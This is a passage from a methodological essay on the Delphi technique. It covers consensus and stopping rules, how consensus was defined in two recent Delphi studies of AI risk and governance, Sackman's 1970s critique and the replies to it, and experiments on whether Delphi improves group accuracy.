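Scheibe and colleagues called an answer stable when it changed by less than 15 per cent between rounds. They chose this figure because it matched the movement away from the most common answer between rounds, which they took to be background noise. The threshold comes from a single class, and they acknowledged that it had no basis in statistical theory. Answers on most of the nine goals were stable by the third round, but the change for the road's appearance rose from 24 to 33 per cent.

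The measure can miss many changes of opinion because it compares the total number of panelists who gave each answer, not each panelist's answers. If five engineers on a panel of 20 switch from 4 to 2 while five lawyers switch from 2 to 4, half the panel has changed its mind but the measured change is zero. Scheibe and colleagues accepted this because they were interested in the opinion of the group. It is a serious limitation for a mixed panel, where an exchange of views between disciplines would be one of the most interesting possible results. Counting how many people in each discipline changed their answers would reveal such an exchange.

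The threshold also works differently in small panels. With ten panellists, a shift of one person is 10 per cent and a shift of two is 20, so the answers are stable only if the totals shift by no more than one person. Here too, the facilitator should compare only people who answered both rounds.

### Stopping at agreement and stopping at stability

In this example, the engineers and lawyers start where they did before, and the lawyers then move.

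| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panellists answering 2 | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Panellists answering 3 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Panellists answering 4 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| **IQR** | 2 | 1.5 | 1 |
| **Change since the previous round** | – | 25% | 25% |

A facilitator who stops when the IQR reaches 1 will stop after the third round and report a consensus. One who waits for stability will hold a fourth round, because a quarter of the panel has just changed its rating. In that round, the lawyers might stay at 3, join the engineers at 4, or decide that they have conceded too much and go back to 2.

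Suppose nobody changes their answer in the second round. Under the stability rule, the facilitator stops and reports that engineers and lawyers disagree. Under the agreement rule, the study continues, and each further round puts the same pressure on the same people to change. It ends only when someone gives way or drops out, or when the facilitator loses patience. Scheibe and colleagues preferred the stability rule for this reason. They thought that the results of a Delphi study were no less important when the panel remained divided, and that divisions deserved special attention because the method pulls answers towards the centre.

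Stability in answers between rounds is a better reason to stop than consensus, but it does not show that panellists have settled on what they believe. Panellists who are tired of the questionnaire also stop changing their answers, especially if the facilitator fills in their previous ones for them.

Birko, Dove and Özdemir (2015) simulated Delphi studies on a computer to examine how panellists' behaviour and panel size affect nine indices of consensus. How readily the simulated experts changed their opinions had a large effect on most of the indices, so a panel of conformists would seem to have reached more consensus than a panel of stubborn people. The IQR was one of two exceptions, but it was the index most affected by panel size, which ranged from 6 to 50. Comparing the IQR of a small panel of lawyers with that of a large panel of engineers could therefore be misleading.

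Many organisers fix the number of rounds in advance. *The Delphi Technique: An Empirical Evaluation of the Optimal Number of Rounds* (1986) reports an experiment in which groups completed six rounds and their answers stabilised after the fourth. This supports RAND's usual four-round design, but studies with two or three rounds may stop while answers are still changing. Organisers who fix the number of rounds can still publish how much the answers changed in the last round.

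### How often studies define consensus

*Defining consensus* (Diamond, Grant and colleagues, 2014) examined a random sample of 100 Delphi studies published between 2000 and 2009. Of these, 98 set out to assess consensus, but only 72 defined it, 64 of them in advance. The most common definition was percentage agreement, with a median threshold of 75 per cent. This measure still dominates in health research, where Schifano and Niederberger found it in 81 per cent of the studies they reviewed.

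Researchers concluded that their panel had reached consensus in 86 of the 100 studies, but they had specified a threshold in advance in only 42 of those. In the rest, they could have chosen one after seeing the answers, when even an honest researcher may favour a threshold the panel has already met, such as 70 per cent when agreement is 72 per cent. Consensus was a reason to stop in only 23 studies, while 70 ended after a set number of rounds.

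The sample is old, and practice may have improved since. But defining consensus in advance solves only part of the problem, because the definition can still be a poor one. Two recent AI studies show how much the details of the definition matter.

### Ninety per cent within one point

The 2025 study of AI risks asked panellists to rate, on five-point scales, how vulnerable various groups were to each risk and how responsible they were for dealing with it. The study's report, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), defines consensus in its main text as at least 90 per cent of answers within one point of the median and more than 60 per cent on it. The supplement gives the second figure as more than 50 per cent. The captions of the charts that mark consensus mention only the 90 per cent band.

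By the rule in the captions, the ten engineers and ten lawyers have reached consensus, since all their answers are within one point of 3. Either version of the full rule correctly excludes them, because nobody answered 3. Saeri and colleagues added the second condition to exclude panels split evenly across three points of the scale. They thought it too strict to expect 90 per cent of experts to choose the same point, which seems reasonable.

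The choice between 50 and 60 per cent matters when two groups are one point apart. If eleven engineers answer 4 and nine lawyers answer 3, the median is 4 and 55 per cent of the panel chose it. That is consensus under the supplement's 50 per cent threshold but not under the main text's 60 per cent. With thirteen engineers and seven lawyers, the share is 65 per cent and the panel meets both thresholds, although every lawyer still gave a lower rating than every engineer.

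The second condition is also easier to meet at the ends of the scale. If the median is 5, more than half the panel must have answered 5, so the 50 per cent version is automatically satisfied, which is not guaranteed when the median is 3. Saeri and colleagues found consensus on 81 per cent of the ratings of groups' vulnerability with a median of 5, but on only 14 per cent of those with a median of 3, and concluded that experts agree most about who is highly vulnerable. Some of that contrast may come from the rule, although the 90 per cent band partly offsets the effect because it covers only two points of the scale when the median is 5 and three when it is 3. The study's data are public, so anyone can check how much the rule matters.

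Saeri and colleagues considered rules based on the IQR or on stability, but judged them less transparent and harder for readers to interpret. That objection is fair for the IQR, which many readers will not know, but weaker for stability, since "one panellist in ten changed their rating in the last round" is easy to understand.

The study set no consensus threshold for its questions about the severity of the risks. Instead, each panellist divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, and the study reports the average distribution. This method records each panellist's uncertainty, but the average can hide a split too. If ten panellists give a catastrophe a probability of 2 per cent and ten give it 38 per cent, the average is 20 per cent.

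### Neutral to unlikely

Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025), in *Governing rapid technological change*, used a different rule in their Policy Delphi on European AI governance. They measured consensus by the largest combined share of answers at neighbouring points on a five-point scale. A share of 80 per cent counted as high consensus, 70 per cent as medium and 60 per cent as low.

One statement was that safety concerns would lead to severe restrictions on ever larger and more capable AI models within the next few years. The published percentages, mean and standard deviation fit a split of 22 answers into one "very unlikely", nine "unlikely", nine "neutral", two "likely" and one "very likely". Ojanen and colleagues combined the "unlikely" and "neutral" answers and reported a high consensus of 82 per cent for "neutral to unlikely".

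But only ten of the 22 panellists, or 45 per cent, thought the restrictions unlikely or very unlikely. The nine who answered "neutral" may have thought the chances about even, or had no opinion. Another statement in the same survey, that AI would develop too fast for governments to keep up, also received the high-consensus label, with 81 per cent answering "likely" or "very likely". A reader who saw only the labels would think the panel equally united on both statements.

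Applying the rules of both studies, and the usual IQR threshold, to the same answers shows how little they have in common.

| Rule | Ten engineers, ten lawyers | European statement on restricting large models |
|---|---|---|
| 90% within one point of the median | 100%: consensus | 91%: consensus |
| The same, plus more than 50% or 60% on the median | 0% on it: no consensus | 41% on it: no consensus |
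| Largest share at two neighbouring points | 50%: no consensus | 82%: high consensus |
| IQR of 1 or less | 2: no consensus | 1: consensus |

The European rule correctly finds no consensus among the engineers and lawyers. It goes wrong when it combines the middle of the scale with one side, because those answers mean different things. Combining only "unlikely" with "very unlikely", and "likely" with "very likely", would avoid this. "Neutral" could stand alone, preferably with a separate option for people who don't know.

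The 82 per cent also comes from a single round. The second questionnaire asked new questions, so the panel could not revise these answers, and their stability is unknown. Ojanen and colleagues wanted to bring out policy options and disagreements rather than produce agreement, and they acknowledge that some of what they found may be neutrality. They also published the full distribution of answers, so readers can see what the label covers.

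### What reporting guidelines ask for

Reporting guidelines list what researchers should disclose when they publish a study. An early one for Delphi studies, *CREDES Criteria*, calls for a clear explanation of how the panel reached consensus and what the researchers did when it didn't.

ACCORD (Accurate Consensus Reporting Document) is a reporting checklist for all methods of seeking consensus in health research, including Delphi. In preparation for it, van Zuuren, Logullo and colleagues (2022) reviewed earlier evidence and advice on reporting in *Existing guidance on reporting of consensus methodology*. The ACCORD team then settled the checklist through its own Delphi study. Under ACCORD, researchers should report how they defined consensus, why they chose that definition, and whether items that had already met it went into later rounds. Researchers who remove agreed items early cannot find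 out whether the agreement would have lasted.

DELPHISTAR, a 2024 guideline for Delphi studies in the health and social sciences, asks researchers to state and justify their criterion for ending the rounds. Writing only "we held three rounds" would not satisfy it. Researchers should also say whether they analysed groups of experts separately or gave some experts more weight.

Neither ACCORD nor DELPHISTAR prescribes a measure or a threshold. A facilitator could follow both and still report a consensus among the ten engineers and ten lawyers by defining consensus in advance as 90 per cent of answers within one point of the median and justifying that definition. DELPHISTAR's item on separate groups might prompt the facilitator to calculate a median for each profession, but the item covers only whether researchers did so.

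## The 1970s dispute over Delphi's scientific standing

In 1974 Harold Sackman of RAND attacked the Delphi method in a study paid for by the Air Force, which had also paid for the first Delphi experiment. He examined about 150 Delphi studies, compiled some 200 criticisms and defended his draft in two seminars. He demanded much of what today's reporting guidelines ask for, but decided that Delphi's faults went too deep for higher standards to fix. He advised companies and governments to stop using the method until experiments had shown that its principles and main applications were sound.

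He criticized "conventional Delphi", meaning RAND's original design and close variations on it, but allowed that it might be useful as an informal exercise. He also admitted that he had not surveyed all the applications, so he could suggest but not prove that most Delphi results were unreliable.

*The Delphi Technique and Educational Planning* (OBrien, 1978) reports that the journal *Technological Forecasting and Social Change* devoted a whole issue to the response to Sackman's report in 1975. Joseph Coates, Peter Goldschmidt and Sam Scheele defended the method. Helmer called the report a "singularly vituperative attack" based almost entirely on misconception, though he accepted that many criticisms of Delphi were justified. Twiss, another writer on forecasting, thought that Sackman's conclusions lacked empirical support but could not be dismissed entirely because RAND had published them.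 That is a poor reason, and an odd one in this dispute, since one of Sackman's complaints was that people give undue weight to prestigious names.

### Reliability and validity

Sackman compared Delphi item by item with the standards the American Psychological Association had published in 1966 for psychometric tests, which measure abilities and attitudes. A test should be reliable, giving similar results when repeated, and valid, measuring what its makers claim. Its makers should also report how large its errors are and whom they tried it on. Delphi organisers rarely did any of this. One comparison of three Delphi studies contained about 50 pages of figures but no measure of error.

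Where figures on reliability did exist, he interpreted them severely. In one case, two groups of experts had forecast the same 55 events. For events expected before 1990, the differences between the two groups' median dates had a standard deviation of 3.54 years. The forecaster Joseph Martino called this a high degree of consistency. Sackman took two standard deviations on either side and concluded that the true median could lie anywhere in a band of 14 years. But a difference between two medians contains the errors of both. If the groups were equally unreliable and their errors independent, the standard deviation for one group is

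3.54 / √2 ≈ 2.5 years

and the band is 10 years wide. That is still imprecise for events at most about 20 years away, and two groups can agree closely and both be wrong.

Validity was the more serious problem. Dalkey had compared panels' answers with almanac facts, but Sackman argued that getting past facts right was little evidence that panels could predict complex future events. Some researchers proposed to check old forecasts by asking experts whether the events had happened, which Sackman called "opinion validated by opinion". He found one forecast with an indisputable outcome. Helmer had used Delphi to predict the 1952 presidential election, and after four rounds his seven panellists converged on Adlai Stevenson, who lost to Dwight Eisenhower. A single election is weak evidence, and Sackman did not claim it proved much.

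Goldschmidt agreed that many Delphi studies were badly done, but objected that criticising a method's applications does not refute the method. This answers the complaint about missing measures of error, which any competent organiser could calculate, but not the complaint about validity, because nobody had properly tested the method's forecasts even when it was used carefully.

Other critics also questioned Delphi's methods, so the case against it did not depend on Sackman's tone or on quarrels within RAND. In *The methodological worth of the Delphi forecasting technique* (1975), Kim Quaile Hill and Jib Fowles of the University of Houston at Clear Lake City found reasons to doubt both the reliability and the validity of Delphi forecasts. Weaver had complained in 1972 that Delphi lacked adequate procedures for distinguishing hope from likelihood.

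### Who counts as an expert

Without a defined population of experts, nobody can say whom a panel represents. Sackman found no study that set out each panellist's training and experience against an objective criterion. One of his examples was a Delphi study that the consultancy Arthur D. Little ran to reach agreement on a safety limit for asbestos in workplace air, with options from 2 to 30 fibres per cubic centimetre. According to a magazine article that Sackman quotes, every member of the health panel except Dr Selikoff had been a paid consultant to the asbestos industry or had received research support from it. Selikoff asked why anyone should guess when studies of workers' deaths had already shown the effects of asbestos.

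Linstone and Turoff classed the choice of panellists as a "virtual" problem that any committee or study group also faces. They were right that a committee full of industry consultants would have been no better. But committee members normally sign their report, whereas only some Delphi studies listed their panellists. The criticism was therefore fair as applied to common practice, and organisers could address it by publishing their selection criteria and their panellists' financial interests.

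Sackman also argued that expertise made little difference to the answers. For several years he had his graduate students, in classes of about a dozen, rank the automation and science events from Gordon and Helmer's 1964 study in the order they expected them to occur. A student's ranking typically had a correlation of about 0.70 with the experts'. He acknowledged that these exercises were informal. The students also had several more years of history to draw on than the experts did. And rankings ignore dates, so a student who put every event 20 years later than the experts did would still have a perfect correlation.

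Other comparisons had similar results. In a Canadian Delphi study of home communication services, Bedford (1972) found few differences between 26 experts and 25 housewives. Rescher had asked 58 senior scientists and science administrators how technology would affect American values. OBrien reports that Welty put the same questions to 192 engineering students and later to 43 sociology students, and found no significant differences between either group and the experts. OBrien found only one clear exception among such comparisons, in which experts produced better health plans than consumers did. The consumers' plans were more innovative, but the experts found them unacceptable.

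This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a difference that is not statistically significant may still be real. In Campbell's dissertation on economic forecasts, the more experienced group was more accurate 20 times, the less experienced group 10 times, and they tied twice. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in ten. Sackman treated this result as marginal, though it is about as consistent with a useful advantage for experience as with no advantage. Many of the other comparisons concerned values or social trends, where specialist knowledge may matter little, and they usually compared experts' answers with other people's answers rather than with the truth.

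His two complaints are in some tension. If experts and laypeople give the same answers, the choice of panellists should not matter much, but it plainly did in the asbestos study. The most likely explanation is that panellists' interests can affect their answers even where their expertise does not.

### Vague questions and quick answers

Sackman criticized Delphi questions as ambiguous. If a questionnaire asked when "mass information utilities" would become commonplace, someone thinking of printed books could answer with the sixteenth century, someone thinking of television with the 1950s, and someone thinking of interactive services in homes across the industrial world with the twenty-first century. He admitted that this example was extreme, but he thought most Delphi questions were ambiguous to a lesser degree. He compared them to the inkblots used in psychological tests, which people interpret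 according to their own ideas. He thought a one-sentence question could not set out all the assumptions behind a complex event, and that a difficult event might need a whole questionnaire.

As evidence he cited a 1930s experiment by McGregor, in which people estimated the US Communist Party's membership for the following year. Among 246 people who had no figures, the middle half of the answers ran from 100,000 to 1,000,000. Among 376 who had seen the correct figures for the past five years, it ran from 33,000 to 38,000. The first group then received figures five times too large, and its range narrowed to between 160,000 and 180,000.

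This question was clear, however; people lacked information, and they gave sensible answers when they had correct figures. The experiment better supports another of Sackman's recommendations, that organisers should give the panel an accurate account of the present before asking about the future. It also shows how strongly the facilitator can influence the panel, since false figures narrowed the range of answers nearly as much as true ones.

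Sackman used his own experience as a panellist to argue that Delphi respondents answer in haste. The organisers of a Bell Canada study told panellists that its 207 questions should take no more than an hour. He finished in 65 minutes, an average of 19 seconds per question, and told the organisers that he had no confidence in his answers. One hostile panellist's experience is weak evidence about how others answered, but an hour is too short for anyone to think hard about 207 questions.

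Delphi's defenders conceded most of these criticisms. Linstone and Turoff included among the common causes of failure rating scales that panellists interpreted differently and organisers underestimating how demanding a Delphi study is. They recommended treating panellists as consultants and paying them. The method also doesn't require haste, since the experts in RAND's bombing experiment answered only a few questions and gave two interviews each. But Delphi was promoted partly as cheap and quick, and paying for a day of each panellist's time removes much of that advantage.

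### Anonymity and pressure to agree

Sackman thought anonymity let everyone avoid responsibility. The facilitator only reports what the experts think, the panellists don't sign their answers, and the official who uses the result can say he followed the best advice available. In the asbestos study, workers harmed by a lax limit would have had trouble finding anyone to blame.

Linstone and Turoff replied that the facilitator's honesty matters in any study, and that misrepresentation is probably more likely to come to light in a Delphi study than in an ordinary group report. This may be true when panellists notice that a summary misstates their own views. But the students in the transport class could not detect a false histogram of other people's answers. The reply also leaves out the panellists' responsibility. A partial remedy is to publish the panellists' names and interests while keeping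 each answer confidential.

Sackman's last major charge was that Delphi manufactures agreement. He reserved the term "authentic consensus" for agreement that people reach by educating one another through information and argument. He believed that Delphi usually failed to produce this, and he drew his explanation from experiments by the psychologist Muzafer Sherif (1936). Sherif put people in a dark room with a single fixed point of light, which seems to move because the eye has nothing to compare it with. People who judged the movement on their own gave very different estimates. When they later heard each other's estimates in groups of two or three, their estimates converged within three sessions. Delphi panels also tend to converge within three or four rounds, and Sackman thought the cause was the same.

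The comparison with Sherif's experiment works best when nobody on the panel knows anything about the question and the median is the only feedback. Sherif's light was not moving, so no participant could know more than the others or give a good reason for an estimate. A lawyer on a panel of engineers, however, can tell them about an unsettled point of liability. Delphi's defenders blamed artificial consensus on facilitators who ignored disagreement, which a better facilitator could prevent, while Sackman blamed the feedback itself. Argument could not settle the dispute, because panels would converge in a similar way under either explanation. Experiments such as those with false feedback showed that the median alone can move people's estimates, but other experiments were needed to find out whether panels become more accurate.

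### A measuring instrument or a structured conversation

Much of the dispute came from a disagreement about what Delphi is for. Sackman judged it as an instrument for turning expert opinion into measurements. Coates saw it as a last resort for problems so complex that no adequate model exists. He thought anyone who valued Delphi as a search for considered judgment rather than data would conclude that Sackman had missed the point. Scheele went further, arguing in his chapter of Linstone and Turoff's collection that a Delphi study produces a shared picture of reality that the panellists negotiate with one another, rather than a set of answers to abstract questions.

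Helmer's defence focused more on forecasting. In *Problems in futures research*, Helmer (1977) argued that the constraints on studying the future force researchers to rely on expert judgment. In *The Utility of Long-Term Forecasting*, Helmer (1977) added that forecasts are often unavoidably inaccurate but can still help planners, and that nobody should judge them by how much uncertainty they convey.

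Coates's defence is convincing when a study's main result is a set of arguments that a minister had not heard before, but much less so when the result is a date. A facilitator who announces that driverless taxis will carry most passengers by 2038, with an interquartile range of nine years, has offered a measurement, and readers may fairly ask how accurate such measurements have been. Even if Delphi is seen as communication, researchers can still test it, for example by checking whether officials who read the panel's arguments make better plans than officials who read a committee's report.

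### Five theories of knowledge

Ian Mitroff and Murray Turoff traced such disagreements to rival theories of knowledge. In their chapter of the 1975 collection, they adapted a scheme by the systems theorist C. West Churchman, which names five approaches to inquiry after five philosophers, the last of whom is the American Edgar Singer. The table applies each approach to the taxi forecast.

| Approach | Grounds for accepting a claim | Applied to the taxi forecast |
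|---|---|---|
| Locke | Observation, and agreement among competent judges | Ask experts for a year and see whether they agree |
| Leibniz | Derivation from a formal model | Calculate the year from a model of costs and demand |
| Kant | A good fit between theory and data, after comparing several models | Compare an engineer's model based on sensor prices with a lawyer's based on past licensing decisions |
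| Hegel | Debate between two opposed views of the same data | Have an optimist and a sceptic interpret the same accident records |
| Singer | Usefulness for a purpose, which is itself open to question | Ask who wants the date, why, and whether the facilitator chose the right question |

Mitroff and Turoff called the original Delphi a pure example of the Lockean approach, because its data are experts' judgments and its test of success is how far they agree. In *Introduction*, their preface to the philosophical chapters, Linstone and Turoff traced this Lockean basis to Helmer and Rescher's 1960 paper and thought the basis adequate for typical technology forecasts but too narrow for the newer uses of Delphi.

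The Lockean approach suits well-defined problems on which experts have good grounds to agree. Mitroff and Turoff warned that, under this approach, agreement may stifle debate when people need it most, and that the judgments that survive may be compromises instead of the best ones. They came close to conceding Sackman's charge about consensus, but he wanted to replace Delphi with rigorous questionnaires, while they wanted to design Delphi studies on other principles.

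Their best illustration of the Hegelian approach comes from a company whose senior executives had split into two camps over a decision that might determine its survival. Richard Mason, a management researcher, interviewed both camps and listed their assumptions side by side, which nobody had done before. He then showed that ordinary operating figures, such as profit and return on investment, were all consistent with both plans. Once the executives saw that they disagreed about assumptions and not, as they had believed, about the figures, they worked out a third plan together. This is a single case with no comparison group, so it shows only that the procedure can work.

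Mitroff and Turoff also replied to people who called Delphi unscientific. They argued that such critics usually assume only formal models count as science. But Sackman was asking for defined samples, repeated trials and comparisons with actual events, so that description does not fit him. A Lockean should want those too, since Lockeans treat experience as the final test.

The scheme does help interpret agreement on panels drawn from several disciplines. On the Lockean view, engineers and lawyers who come to agree have confirmed each other's judgment. On the Kantian view, they were invited because each group could describe the problem differently, so the panel loses one of those descriptions if one group simply adopts the other's.

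### After the dispute

By the late 1970s, Delphi's defenders had conceded a good deal. Linstone and Turoff acknowledged that use of the method had grown much faster than controlled research on it, and their book ends with a checklist of pitfalls that includes illusory expertise, sloppy execution and overselling. Organisers could address many of the faults Sackman found by wording questions better and paying panellists for their time, but these changes could not show that panels forecast accurately, or that feedback makes panellists better informed rather than merely making their answers more alike. O'Brien reviewed the evidence in 1978 and concluded that Delphi's validity had still not been established after 25 years.

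Despite Sackman's advice, RAND returned to Delphi in the 1980s, when its researchers and colleagues at UCLA developed the RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method, a modified Delphi for deciding which patients should have a given medical procedure. Typically, nine clinicians receive a review of the evidence and privately rate the procedure from 1 to 9 for many specific kinds of patient. They then meet, discuss their ratings with a moderator and rate again. They do not have to agree. This design meets several of Sackman's objections, because the panellists start from the same evidence, consider specific cases and can argue face to face. The meeting also removes some of Delphi's anonymity.

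RAND also runs ExpertLens, an online system in which panellists rate items, see the group's answers, discuss the results in a moderated forum and revise their ratings. In 2023 RAND published guidance on conducting and appraising Delphi panels. Its website still offers Sackman's report, with a summary advising against using Delphi until experiments have established its principles and methods.

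## Experiments on whether Delphi makes groups more accurate

Sackman wanted experiments to decide whether Delphi works, and a few already existed when he wrote. To test accuracy, researchers need questions whose answers they know or will soon learn, so most have used almanac facts or forecasts a few months ahead. They also need to compare the panel's final answer with another answer. This can be the panel's own first-round answer, given before anyone has seen feedback, or the answer of a group that meets and talks. It can also be the average from a statistical group, whose members answer separately without exchanging anything.

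### What averaging does by itself

A Delphi panel's final answer is usually better than a typical panellist's first guess. This says little for Delphi, because averaging alone almost guarantees it. Dalkey pointed out in his 1969 report that the median is always at least as close to the truth as half of the individual answers. If the truth lies above the median, for example, everyone below the median is further away from it. The mean has a similar property. If T is the true value and m is the mean of the answers x₁ to xₙ, then

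|m − T| ≤ (|x₁ − T| + … + |xₙ − T|) / n

The error of the mean guess is never larger than the average individual error, and it is smaller whenever some people guess too high and others too low.

Suppose the true answer to a question is 50 per cent and five panellists answer 20, 40, 50, 70 and 95. Their average error is 21 points, but their mean is 55, which is only 5 points off. After feedback they answer 35, 45, 50, 65 and 70, with a mean of 53. The average individual error has fallen from 21 points to 11, but the group's mean is only 2 points closer to the truth. The final mean is 18 points more accurate than a typical first answer. Averaging accounts for 16 of those points and iteration for 2, so a single-round survey would have gained the 16 with much less work.

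In Dalkey's experiments, the least accurate students were wrong by an average factor of about 8, and the most accurate by about 1.6. When he randomly assigned the students' real answers to imaginary students, the spread of scores looked much the same, apart from some extra people with very poor scores. Most of the difference between students was therefore luck, and averaging is good at removing random errors.

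### What feedback added in Dalkey's experiments

Dalkey measured what iteration adds by comparing the group's median before and after feedback on 220 almanac questions. The median became more accurate on 89 questions, stayed the same on 80 and became less accurate on 51. Of the medians that changed, 64 per cent improved, which is unlikely to be due to chance. Losses did not outnumber gains in any of the eleven groups compared.

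This is the best evidence for Delphi from RAND's programme, but the improvement was small, as Dalkey acknowledged. The answers converged much more than they improved. For any given spread of answers, the median was typically further from the truth in the second round than in the first, so anyone who judged the second-round answers by their agreement would have trusted them too much. Dalkey concluded that the students had converged too far.

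He also found that the students who kept their answers had, on the whole, been more accurate in the first round than those who changed them, as the optimistic account of feedback requires.

But the less accurate students' movement towards the group's mean could not explain the whole improvement. Suppose the truth is 100, the people who keep their answers average 90, and an equal number who change theirs average 50. The group's mean is 70. If the others drift up towards 70, the group's mean rises, but it can't pass 90. Yet after feedback, the number of questions on which the whole group was more accurate than the people who had kept their answers rose from 94 to 125. Dalkey found that students also changed their answers more the further they were from the truth, even when they were equally far from the median. This effect was much weaker than the pull of the median, and he could not explain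 it.

One possible explanation is that people simply do better when they think again. Dalkey tested this by having two groups answer a second time without feedback, one a day later and the other half an hour later. Both groups then received feedback and answered a third time. A control group received feedback straight after the first round. Each group had 20 questions.

| | Median improved | Unchanged | Got worse |
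|---|---|---|---|
| Second answer a day later, no feedback | 9 | 2 | 9 |
| The same group's third answer, after feedback | 6 | 8 | 6 |
| Second answer half an hour later, no feedback | 4 | 9 | 7 |
| The same group's third answer, after feedback | 9 | 6 | 5 |
| Control group's second answer, after feedback | 8 | 7 | 5 |

As Dalkey wrote, the groups did not improve without feedback. He also reported definite improvement with feedback, but the group that waited a day gained nothing from it. In total, 23 of the 39 medians that changed after feedback improved, compared with 13 of the 29 that changed without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The earlier RAND experiment with a control group had also found that feedback did not improve accuracy. Iteration with feedback seems to help a little, but these experiments are too small to show that the feedback is the reason.

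### Delphi against discussion

Delphi's inventors meant it to replace the committee, so its comparison with discussion matters more to most users. In Dalkey's first test, ten graduate students split into two groups of five. Each group answered ten questions by discussion and ten by questionnaire, with the methods swapped between the groups. The discussions were quite orderly. Each group drew a leader at random, listed what it knew, and worked out several ways to reach an estimate before choosing one. The questionnaires gave the more accurate answer 13 times and the discussions 7 times. Chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about one time in four.

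In a second test, 23 people answered 20 questions, saw the medians and quartiles, answered again, and then discussed the questions in groups of two or three before answering a third time. Feedback improved the overall median on eight questions and worsened it on four. Discussion then improved it on nine and worsened it on eight. Dalkey's summary that discussion more often than not makes estimates less accurate is stronger than these figures support.

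Campbell's dissertation on economic forecasts reported a stronger result. The Delphi groups were more accurate on 13 of the 16 series and the other groups on 2. The other groups could talk freely and use any method, so it is unclear exactly which methods Delphi outperformed. Economic series also tend to rise and fall together, so the 13 wins are weaker evidence than 13 independent successes would be.

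Afterwards, Campbell had all the groups discuss some of the series face to face. Discussion made the Delphi groups' answers worse in seven cases out of nine but improved the other groups' answers in six out of nine. This difference may be due more to the groups' starting points than to discussion itself. The Delphi groups had less room to improve, and Dalkey found that when a group's first answer was already very accurate, any change was likely to make it worse.

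The groups' initial accuracy also affects how one reads Brockhoff's experiment with bank employees. Besides the Delphi groups, he ran face-to-face groups of four, seven, eight and ten people, who wrote down their own estimates before talking and then had to agree on one. He compared the agreed answers with the third Delphi round and found that Delphi was more accurate on facts but less accurate on forecasts. He drew no general conclusion. The table adds the errors before any exchange and after the fifth round, calculated from his figures for each group. Every entry is a geometric mean, which gives very large errors less weight than an ordinary average would.

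| Typical error | Facts | Forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Discussion groups, before talking | 16% | 13% |
| Discussion groups, agreed answer | 17% | 16% |
| Delphi groups, round 1 | 19% | 25% |
| Delphi groups, round 3 | 13% | 21% |
| Delphi groups, round 5 | 18% | 21% |

The discussion groups' final forecasts were more accurate only because their initial forecasts were much more accurate, perhaps because the random draw gave them easier questions. Discussion made their forecasts worse. The Delphi groups started with larger errors but reduced them on both forecasts and factual questions, so they improved more than the discussion groups on both. However, continuing to the fifth round would have erased most of the gain on factual questions. With four small groups of each kind, these results are only suggestive.

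### Where RAND found larger gains

A few years after the 1968 experiments, Dalkey seemed less interested in comparing Delphi with discussion. In *Group Judgment Technology*, he and Shure wrote that Delphi was slightly better than face-to-face groups, but that much larger improvements had come from using a bigger group, providing extra information, selecting a more competent subgroup and correcting for bias.

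To study the effect of group size, Dalkey drew imaginary groups of different sizes from the students' answers. The average error fell as the groups grew and was still falling at 29 members, the largest size he examined. Larger groups were also more reliable, meaning that two groups of the same size gave more similar answers. No member of these imaginary groups had seen anyone else's answer, so the whole gain came from averaging. Brockhoff found no such pattern in his real groups. His largest groups did best on forecasts but worst on factual questions.

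The correction for bias was even easier, because a facilitator could make it in a minute without asking the panel anything more. People tend to underestimate large, uncertain quantities, so the median is usually too low. RAND's researchers arranged the answers from lowest to highest and took the one 63 per cent of the way up instead of the median. Over a very large number of answers, this reduced the error, measured on a logarithmic scale, by about 30 per cent. However, they could choose 63 per cent only because they knew the true answers and could see which way people erred, whereas nobody knows in advance whether a panel's forecasts for driverless taxis will be too early or too late.

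### Counting wins and losses

Rowe and Wright (1999), in *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool*, reported that Delphi groups outperformed statistical groups in 12 studies, did worse in two and tied in two. Delphi groups also outperformed ordinary discussion groups in five studies, did worse in one and tied in two. They found no consistent advantage for Delphi over other structured methods.

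If Delphi made no difference, a result as lopsided as 12 to 2 would turn up only about once in 80 such counts, so it is fairly good evidence that iteration adds something to averaging. A result as lopsided as 5 to 1 would turn up about once in five, so the evidence that Delphi beats discussion is much weaker. It also depends on which studies are included. Graefe and Armstrong (2010), in *Comparing face-to-face meetings, nominal groups, Delphi and prediction markets*, dropped two papers that had not measured accuracy on numerical questions, which reduced the count to 3 to 1. Such tallies also count small and large improvements equally, so they can't be used to judge whether the extra rounds are worth the effort.

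Woudenberg's earlier review (1991) is often contrasted with this one. Häder (1996), in *Zur Evaluation der Delphi-Technik*, a German working paper, quotes it at length. Woudenberg reviewed 14 studies and concluded that accuracy depended largely on factors other than the method, such as the leader's ability, the participants' motivation and the quality of their instructions. Woudenberg also doubted that Delphi could be expected to be reliable. But Graefe and Armstrong read the same review as finding a slight advantage for Delphi over unstructured discussion. The two reviews seem to differ more on how much a small and uneven advantage matters than on the results themselves.

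Some of the tests also scored groups against doubtful answers. In one, participants chose the equipment that the crew of a spacecraft stranded on the Moon would need, and Delphi produced the choices closest to the list that NASA experts considered correct. Woudenberg questioned whether that list was right. A panel can score well on such a test by thinking as the experts do, which is useful but not the same as being accurate.

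Rowe, Wright and Bolger (1991), in *Delphi: A reevaluation of research and theory*, offered a reason why the gains are so small. Interaction can make groups less accurate, for instance when a loud member dominates, or more accurate when members learn from one another. Delphi prevents some of the loss, but the feedback that facilitators usually supply is so limited that it also removes the chance to learn, and the two effects roughly cancel out. If so, the experimental results apply more to panels that exchange medians than to panels that exchange good arguments.

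It is difficult to check from the published experiments whether Delphi makes groups more accurate. *Introduction to Paper and Commentaries on the Delphi Technique*, written to accompany the 1999 review, notes that there are few validation studies and that they often leave out the relevant conditions. Häder thought that the search for a general verdict had failed and that researchers should test particular designs on particular kinds of question.

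In 1994 and 1995, Häder tested Delphi using the results of public opinion surveys. In two tests, with 20 and 32 participants, experts estimated over three rounds how the public had answered. The group's error rose on 21 of the 58 tasks and fell on 37, or 64 per cent, the same as Dalkey's figure for the medians that changed. The error fell on nine of the ten tasks about survey questions with four possible answers, but on only three of the eight about questions with two. On 12 of the 58 tasks, the true value lay outside the entire range of final answers.

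### Delphi, nominal groups, meetings and markets

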